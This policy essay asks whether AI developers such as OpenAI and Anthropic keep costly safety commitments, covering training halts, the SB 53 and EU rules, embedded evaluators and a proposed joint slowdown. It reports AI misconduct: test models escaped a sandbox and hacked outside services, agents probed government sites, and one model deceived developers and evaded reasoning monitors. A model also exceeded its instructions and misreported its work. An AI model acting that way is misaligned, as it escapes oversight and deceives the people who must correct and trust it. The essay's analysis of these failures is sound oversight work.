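Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety published a statement saying Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, shortly before the company's shares began trading on November 19. On the first day of trading, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns,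 spoke at the protest.

Several prominent safety researchers had also broken with Anthropic in the preceding months, some arguing that it had pushed the whole industry closer to such self-improvement. These reactions are evidence that Anthropic had lost trust among people concerned about AI safety, but they don't measure how safe its models are. Anthropic still held the largest initial public offering on record.

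### A delay that no rule required

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve security and alignment, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), no specific incident prompted the decision. Nolan reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

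Amodei still called a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". But Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that he considered six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model that advances the state of the art to help develop later ones. Amodei proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the industry. The difference roughly indicates how much longer Anthropic thinks developers can wait if they all have to.

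Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, was not persuaded by the wider strategy. He thinks that when Anthropic races to build superintelligence to set a good example, it pushes its competitors to race too.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

A developer that waits falls further behind the faster its competitors move, but a company without competitors can't fall behind however fast the technology changes. Speed and competition therefore increase each other's effects, and we can't fully separate those effects by studying a single company's record.

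The timing suggests that competition mattered before the latest acceleration. Anthropic broadened its escape clause in October 2024 to cover less careful competitors, a year before the period in which METR found faster progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay, Amodei (2026) dated the very rapid advance that alarmed him to roughly that summer, months after version 3.0. That advance cannot have caused the February decision, although AI was already a fast-moving industry by then.

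If Karnofsky was right about incentives, Anthropic should have become more willing to admit that it had met a threshold once such an admission no longer triggered a pause. The November statement fits this prediction, but faster progress could also explain it, since Anthropic had more to admit. The August report fits less well, because Anthropic chose the more reassuring figure even though a higher one would not have forced it to pause.

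Identifying commercial pressure would require internal records of how Anthropic's leaders weighed revenue against research. The share price offers only a hint. It rose 15.9 percent on the day Anthropic announced the delay, so investors evidently did not react badly to the news. But Nolan also reported rumours that the company had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption, which may have affected the price.

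Speed has a clearer effect on rules that have little to do with competitors. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval, dropped specific test methods, repeatedly redefined its AI research threshold and received biological results too late to settle how risky its latest models were. A company without competitors would have had some of these problems if its models had improved as quickly.

Competition and the long lead times of future safeguards explain why Anthropic dropped its pause commitment better than speed does. Anthropic kept ASL-3, which it had already built at a cost it called reasonable, and stopped promising to wait for protections that might take years. The November delay shows that it could tolerate waiting six weeks alone. The SL5 task force's draft allowed about 33 months to reach its standard, so waiting for SL5 could have meant a pause more than twenty times as long.

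## Have AI developers kept safety commitments that were costly to keep?

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment before the commitment ever required it to stop work. OpenAI's record is more useful for judging what happens when keeping a safety promise requires a sacrifice, because since 2023 the company has had to choose several times between caution and its computing power, testing schedule or release date.

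### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI gave a new team, Superalignment, four years to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised this work 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by that date. In May 2024, ten months into the four years, the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI described the change as spreading the work across its research groups. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests.

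Speed is a poor excuse for this failure, because OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the computing capacity it had in 2023, an amount that did not grow with the company. If capacity had doubled every year, that amount would have fallen to 2.5 percent of the total after three years, so the pledge should have become easier to keep. But other teams' demands were growing too, and a product earns money sooner than research on AI that doesn't exist yet. The teams Repenning and Sterman studied made the same choice under pressure.

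The pledge was also hard to enforce because it set no yearly amounts. At any time before 2027, OpenAI could have said it would provide the rest later.

### From months of testing to days

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving its staff and outside testers only days to check new models for severe risks. Testers had six months to test GPT-4, and people familiar with the process blamed competition for the change. OpenAI didn't dispute that testing took less time, but said it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. Its head of safety systems said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

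Automated tests can replace many hours of human work. But one person who tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing. If a tester needs time to think of a new way to misuse a model, running the old tests faster won't help. Dierickx and Cool argued that this kind of work can't be sped up by spending more money.

OpenAI had not promised a minimum length of testing, so the shorter schedule by itself broke no commitment. OpenAI came closer to breaking its commitment to test versions of its models specially trained to bring out dangerous abilities. The newspaper found that the company had run these tests only to a limited extent and with an older model. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed way to run such tests and that it was open about its methods in its published reports.

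Three months later, OpenAI did delay a release for more testing. Anyone would be able to download and adapt the model, so OpenAI could not withdraw it later. The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes OpenAI's head of research as saying, "This one can't be deprecated." The model came out on August 5, about three weeks later than planned. OpenAI was evidently still willing to take extra time when it could not undo a mistake.

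### What OpenAI promised for "Critical" models

The most expensive test of a safety framework so far came in August 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two main capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, because it could do serious damage from inside the company. The April 2025 version of the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet the Critical standard.

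OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity. It can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

### The July break-in and the August slowdown

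In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing broke out of a controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) does not name. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and an unreleased model.

OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models on its research computers wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It checked each kind of work before resuming it. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward) on the latest models it planned to release.

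On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from several days of tests that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It announced this the next day and paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. The pause was cautious, since OpenAI did not definitely rate Astra as Critical until September 1.

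On August 18, the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Many other Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure computers. Smaller training runs continued, as did some Astra training that met the new requirements. The pause was narrower than the word implies, as eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out.

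OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on August 28, while OpenAI still held back some smaller experimental runs. The large run was for later versions of Astra, so the longest part of the halt may not have delayed the first version. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 27 days after its warning.

### Were the safeguards good enough?

OpenAI restricted GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the rest of the model went first to selected organisations and was due to reach paying customers within days. OpenAI had also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests. In tests that used tricks to get forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic monitors could stop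 a task if the model seemed to be doing something unauthorised.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour behind the July break-in. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding computers instead. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack them in 56 percent of the tests, and Astra never did.

*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes a late-September report by the UK's AI Security Institute, whose test results were less reassuring than OpenAI's. In the institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than OpenAI's earlier models, and created fake identities to deceive software developers. The model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so its behaviour in real use may differ. But the same doubt applies to OpenAI's own tests, and a clean result on one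 test built around the last accident is weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

One safeguard had also become less dependable. OpenAI's monitors rely partly on reading the reasoning a model writes down as it works, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. This is a small but clear case of capability turnover, because OpenAI expanded a monitoring method in August and then released a model in September that was harder to monitor with it.

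The framework requires OpenAI to reduce the risk sufficiently, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. OpenAI also wrote the detailed security requirements for Critical models during the same weeks it had to meet them. On a strict reading, it should have halted all further development of Astra until those requirements existed. It halted only the work that fell short of its new controls, which it was still defining on August 18. OpenAI arguably fulfilled the purpose of its promise more fully than it followed the exact wording.

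### What the slowdown cost

OpenAI has written of "great cost and delays" to its research but has not given a total. It had not announced a release date for Astra, so outsiders can't calculate the delay exactly. The delay was probably a matter of weeks, because the halt in July and August lasted two weeks and OpenAI would have spent some of the 27 days between the warning and the release on testing anyway. The hold on the largest run lasted at least four weeks if it began with the July halt.

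OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by the work it monitors, though the figure varies a good deal. From August 7, OpenAI applied the monitoring whenever Astra used tools inside the company, and at release it added similar monitoring for customers' use of tools. This expense is more like the 2023 pledge than a pause, because it recurs every month. OpenAI may be tempted to cut it when computing power is scarce, so a few months of compliance can't show whether the monitoring will last.

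OpenAI also took a commercial risk by announcing the slowdown days after Anthropic had insisted that its own safeguards were solid enough for it not to slow down. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that by September 2, Anthropic had paused some of its training after incidents of its own.

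OpenAI gave up little to keep its promise, mainly because the missing safeguards were quick to build. It took weeks to isolate computers, extend monitoring and retrain a model to refuse requests. If Critical status had required the protection against state attackers that the SL5 task force expects to take years, keeping the same promise would have meant giving up its place in the industry. No leading developer is yet known to have given up its place to keep a safety commitment.

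### The framework or the break-in?

OpenAI denied that its new measures were simply a reaction to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company described them as part of a broader tightening as models grow more capable. The order of events supports that description for some of the measures, but not for the most expensive one.

OpenAI links the two-week training halt to the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff told a security conference earlier that week, before the company reached its conclusion about Astra, that it was slowing down testing to improve security. OpenAI took other steps because of the Critical finding, including applying the strictest security requirements, monitoring all of Astra's tool use and limiting who could use its cyber abilities.

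The framework could not have prevented the break-in by itself. GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only High, so the rules for Critical models did not apply to it during development. OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for customers at the time would have stopped the attack, but the models were running without them in an internal test. Before July, OpenAI also did not monitor every training run and test in which models used tools.

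Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, suggests that OpenAI's slowdown may have been the first by a leading developer because of what its own model could do, but asks whether it came too late. OpenAI's test agents had escaped at least three times in the three weeks before. John Strand, who owns a security company, said in *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* (Muncaster, 2026) that the AI companies had warned everyone else about the need for safeguards more than a year earlier but had not added them themselves.

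The break-in explains the training halt better, and the framework explains the limits on release better, though we can't observe what OpenAI would have done without either one. Without the break-in, it might have treated the August 6 result as a reason for more tests. It would probably have secured its research computers even without the framework, but it would have had less reason to restrict customers' access to Astra.

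### A second halt and a cancelled model

Incidents continued after the August requirements. On September 25, OpenAI again halted training of its latest models, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites that summer. This behavior did not appear to expose private information. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and expected to have to pause again.

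Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger for this halt. In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had restarted its largest run less than five weeks earlier under requirements meant to prevent such access, so it may have restarted too early. On October 23, four weeks after the halt, OpenAI announced that it had resumed training. This time it barred internet access entirely while training its most advanced models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Both explanations for the halt involve incidents rather than a model crossing a threshold.

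Three days into the second halt, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its instructions without checking back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it truthfully reported what it had done.

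This decision is hard to attribute to a published rule. OpenAI had said that models with Critical cyber abilities must meet a very high standard of alignment (behaving as intended), but it had not published a pass mark. An outsider therefore couldn't have predicted the cancellation and would have had no grounds to complain if OpenAI had released the model. Jackson praises the company but argues that a private firm should not make such decisions alone.

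OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. But its rapid releases probably limited the damage. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, notes that OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month. OpenAI planned to use the same base model for later versions, so it kept most of its investment, and GPT-6.2 Astra was available by November. Firefox's six-week schedule gave Mozilla's developers a similar advantage. A company that releases one model every two years would lose far more by cancelling it.

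### Short promises and long ones

OpenAI's behaviour fits the prediction that if-then commitments outlast long-term pledges of resources. It broadly followed its rule for Critical models but abandoned its computing pledge before a quarter of the promised period had passed. The form of a promise does not explain Anthropic's behaviour, however. Anthropic dropped an if-then commitment to pause and met a goal on its safety roadmap three months before the deadline.

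The length of the sacrifice fits these cases better. OpenAI's halts lasted weeks and Anthropic's roadmap goal took months, while the computing pledge covered four years and Anthropic's pause could have lasted as long. But OpenAI did not always accept even a short delay. It did not test its models for longer in 2025, though doing so would have delayed each one by only weeks or months. No rule required it to wait, and it had faced no embarrassing public incident.

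OpenAI may not keep its rule in its present form either. On August 18, with Astra close to the Critical threshold, the company announced that it would revise the framework. The revision may strengthen the rule, since OpenAI promised to cover training more fully. But if OpenAI weakens the rule after following it once, that would count against the prediction.

A handful of cases can't prove any of this. If exactly two of four promises fail, and two of the four are short and two long, chance alone would make both failures the long ones one time in six. The cases are also not a random sample, because reporters notice dramatic halts and broken promises more than routine compliance. Most come from one company. The promises that OpenAI kept were tested in 2026, when break-ins were public and it was preparing to sell shares, whereas the computing pledge failed two years earlier, when few people outside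 the field were watching.

| What OpenAI promised | For how long | What it cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of its 2023 computing power for research on controlling superhuman AI | Four years | Computing power that other teams wanted | OpenAI dissolved the team after ten months |
| Tests on versions trained to bring out dangerous abilities | No end date | Extra testing time for each model | By 2025 it had done this only to a limited extent, and overall testing time had fallen from months to days |
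| Adequate safeguards while developing and before releasing a Critical model | Until the safeguards were ready | Weeks of delay and about 20 percent more computing power for monitored work | OpenAI halted some work, then released GPT-6 Astra with restrictions |
| No return to training in September 2026 without additional safeguards | Until OpenAI was confident in them | Four weeks of halted training | Training resumed in October without internet access |
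| No specific promise covering GPT-6.1 Astra's test results | – | A planned October release | OpenAI cancelled the release |

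## Can outside obligations or a joint slowdown make safety commitments last?

AI developers wrote their own safety promises and could revise them at will. A promise is harder for a company to abandon if someone else can enforce it, and easier to keep if competitors accept the same delay. Governments and developers tried both approaches in 2025 and 2026. California and the European Union set rules for how companies revise their safety frameworks, and two developers let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Then, in September 2026, the heads of the leading developers called for slower progress across the industry, which would give every developer more time to keep whatever promises it had made.

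### California's duty to explain a revision

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. Its framework requirements apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says these companies must publish a framework, comply with it and review it at least once a year. If a company makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

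The duty to comply is the larger change. A developer that ignored its own framework used to risk mainly its reputation. Now California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty (Morrison Foerster, 2025). But the law caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, a tiny sum for a company like Anthropic, which raised $81 billion in its share sale.

SB 53 lets a company lower its standards as long as it publishes the new text and a reason. A developer can replace a promise to pause with a promise to write a report, and from then on has to comply only with the weaker version. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the law doesn't define "material modification", so each company initially decides which changes it has to explain. Zhu found that developers still left many changes unidentified after the duty took effect, though a court might define a material change differently than Zhu does.

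Thirty days is also a long time in this industry. Versions 3.2 and 3.3 of Anthropic's policy took effect 27 days apart, so if Anthropic had waited the full 30 days to justify version 3.2, version 3.3 would already have replaced it.

The duty to comply could even encourage vaguer promises. Vague promises are harder to break, so a company's lawyers have a reason to write "may" instead of "will" and to leave out numbers.

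### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks for a fuller account of each revision, but signing it is voluntary. Signatories assess their frameworks every twelve months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate or they aren't following it. Every update needs a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. The company sends the update to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, within five business days of confirming it.

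Because the changelog covers every update, a company can't avoid explaining a change by calling it immaterial. But the public may see only a summary of the framework. Companies also set their own limits on acceptable risk, so a signatory can still weaken a commitment if it argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Unlike California's law, the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, whatever they promise in their own frameworks. Developers can show compliance by following the Code, but a company that refuses to sign it, as Meta did, has to show compliance another way.

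| | SB 53 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to follow it | Large developers | Companies that sign |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every twelve months, or sooner if there are doubts |
| Account of a revision | Public justification for a material change, within 30 days | Changelog for every update, given to the AI Office within five business days |
| What a company can still weaken | Any commitment, if it publishes the change and a reason | Any commitment that goes beyond the AI Act |
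| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | None for breaking the Code, but 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |

California could seek penalties from January 2026, and under the AI Act, the Commission could fine these developers from August 2, 2026. As of early December, neither appears to have publicly penalised a company over a revised framework. Until one does, companies won't know how strictly a regulator will judge a weak explanation for a revision.

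### Evaluators inside the company

A regulator can read a company's promises in its framework, but someone with access to the company's work has to check whether it keeps them. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can insist on narrow redactions. METR was in a weaker position when it reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report, because Anthropic could have blocked that review. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

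OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each examine an agreed part of OpenAI's work. The four publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If a developer releases a new model every three months, a three-month delay means readers see the findings on a model only after its successor is out.

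In a fast industry, continuous access is better than periodic audits for finding new problems. Suppose an auditor visits every six months and takes three months to report. A problem that arises at a random time will be reported six months later on average, three months for the next visit and three for the report. By then, a developer that releases a model every three months will have released two more. An evaluator who works in the building might notice the problem within days, much as Zap's executives noticed their coming cash shortage from weekly figures.

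Resident evaluators can also see work that an audit of finished models would miss. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in an internal test. Amodei wants evaluators to examine both the models and how companies train them.

Periodic audits still have advantages. Asking the same questions in each audit makes it easier to compare results across companies and years. Auditors who visit briefly are also less likely to get used to a company's habits, whereas resident evaluators may hesitate to criticise people they work with every day. Barkett and colleagues list this loss of independence as a cause of drift. METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, but any loss of its independence would affect oversight of both.

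Amodei likens embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors work only because the government can impose serious penalties. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology similarly argues in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) that outside testing also needs common standards, a way to report failures outside the company, and a duty to fix them.

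SB 53 could provide some of the missing enforcement. If an evaluator reported that a large developer had not followed its own framework, the attorney general would have evidence of a violation. But the developer could avoid this by changing the framework first or by ending the evaluators' access, which is voluntary. According to Rubio-Licht, OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require embedded evaluators.

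Even good access for outside evaluators has limits, because some models can detect when they are being tested. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that disclosure is effective when a company is hiding how a simple system works, but much less effective when the system itself can game its evaluation. Rost compared only six forms of oversight and was the only rater, so this is a hypothesis, but it is still a reason not to rely on access alone, however many evaluators a company admits.

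### The September call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He cited the July break-in and the rapid progress since the summer. He worried that within six to twelve months, a group of AI agents that behaved as badly as those in the break-in but were more capable might be able to take over the entire internet.

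Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He believed there was now plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the other leaders agreed quickly. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis added their support that day, though Hassabis said the details still needed work.

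Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- Developers admit embedded evaluators.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei ranked possible international agreements by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still.

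A joint slowdown would reduce the competitive disadvantage that made Anthropic's pause commitment so burdensome. A developer that waits for a safeguard falls less far behind if its rivals release models less often, and if they all wait, none falls behind.

### Competition, profit and the White House

Competition from China limits how far American companies can slow down. Amodei wrote that if they slow by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. In November he estimated that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Even twelve months is much less than the 33 months that the SL5 task force allowed for its security standard. Better security would help protect the lead, since the theft of a model could erase it immediately.

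Profit is another obstacle. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf points out that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. Altman, by contrast, said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said their proposal would otherwise look like an attempt to shape regulation in their favour.

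The Trump administration preferred voluntary measures. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee.

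The accord created no legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", and it did nothing to slow development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei signed it but called it only a start.

### What had changed by December

The first of Amodei's three steps made the most progress, with evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Each company also slowed down on its own, through OpenAI's training halts and Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait before using new models in research. But developers had no joint limit on the pace of progress. On the third step, Amodei welcomed White House moves to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

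In November Amodei outlined a federal law that would, among other things, block the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. That provision closely resembles the pause commitment Anthropic dropped nine months earlier, except that it would apply to every developer and the government would enforce it. Lotz reports that Amodei wants states to still be able to set stricter rules in most areas, so such a law would not necessarily replace SB 53.

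The voluntary delays probably gained little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, and thinks this figure is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic delayed one stage of training while its research continued.

Waiting periods do more, because they interrupt the process in which each model helps build the next. Lifland expects that full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid acceleration. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei proposed for the whole industry, would postpone it by about two months. Lifland stresses that these estimates are very uncertain.

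A short delay can be useful if the developer finishes a safeguard in that time. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up by delaying. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one stage of training and moved its computers to the next. METR's staff inside the company may be able to find out.

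### Rules that age with the models

A rule written for today's models may do little good, or even cause harm, when the next ones arrive. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that this is partly why Anthropic did not push for detailed safety rules in 2023 and 2024. Nobody yet knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws such as SB 53.

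By June, Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify mandatory testing in four areas, including cybersecurity and biological weapons. In September he also called for a slower pace. If his proposals needed such a large addition within three months, a legislature that takes years to pass a law will struggle to keep up.

SB 53 partly avoids the problem of outdated requirements because companies write their own frameworks and can update them as models change, but this freedom also lets them weaken their promises. A stricter law would have to fix some requirements in advance and accept that a few will become outdated, unless it allowed a regulator to revise them. SB 53 itself uses a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ operations to determine which developers it covers, and Bengio and colleagues found that such thresholds were already becoming outdated.

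A waiting period should stay useful longer than a list of tests, because it doesn't depend on predicting which abilities will be dangerous. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the period. But his version applies only to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by making many small improvements. Lifland's estimate of a two-month delay assumes that the wait applies to every improvement, however small.

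### Antitrust and verification

American law generally lets a company delay its own product, but the Sherman Act forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. By September 20, eight days after Amodei's essay, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver.

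People disagree about whether such a waiver is necessary. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one a ruse and argue that safety talks can go ahead if they are structured properly. Altman also said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to work on safety. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing law could already distinguish genuine safety cooperation from collusion.

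Whether a joint slowdown can make safety commitments last may depend on what companies agree to do. Sharing test methods leaves them free to compete, while agreeing on when to release new models comes much closer to restricting supply. A law that imposed the same waiting period on every company would make a private agreement unnecessary.

Companies will also keep to a slowdown only if they can tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Anyone can see a release, but a company could secretly break a waiting period by letting its researchers use a new model a few weeks early. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for checking such promises. Evaluators could check American developers, but China would have to agree to some form of inspection before anyone could check its companies.

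Whether a slowdown requires China's agreement depends on how long the safety work will take. Amodei hopes that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and American companies might gain much of that time without losing their lead. Lifland expects the work to take many years, which would make an agreement with China necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed.
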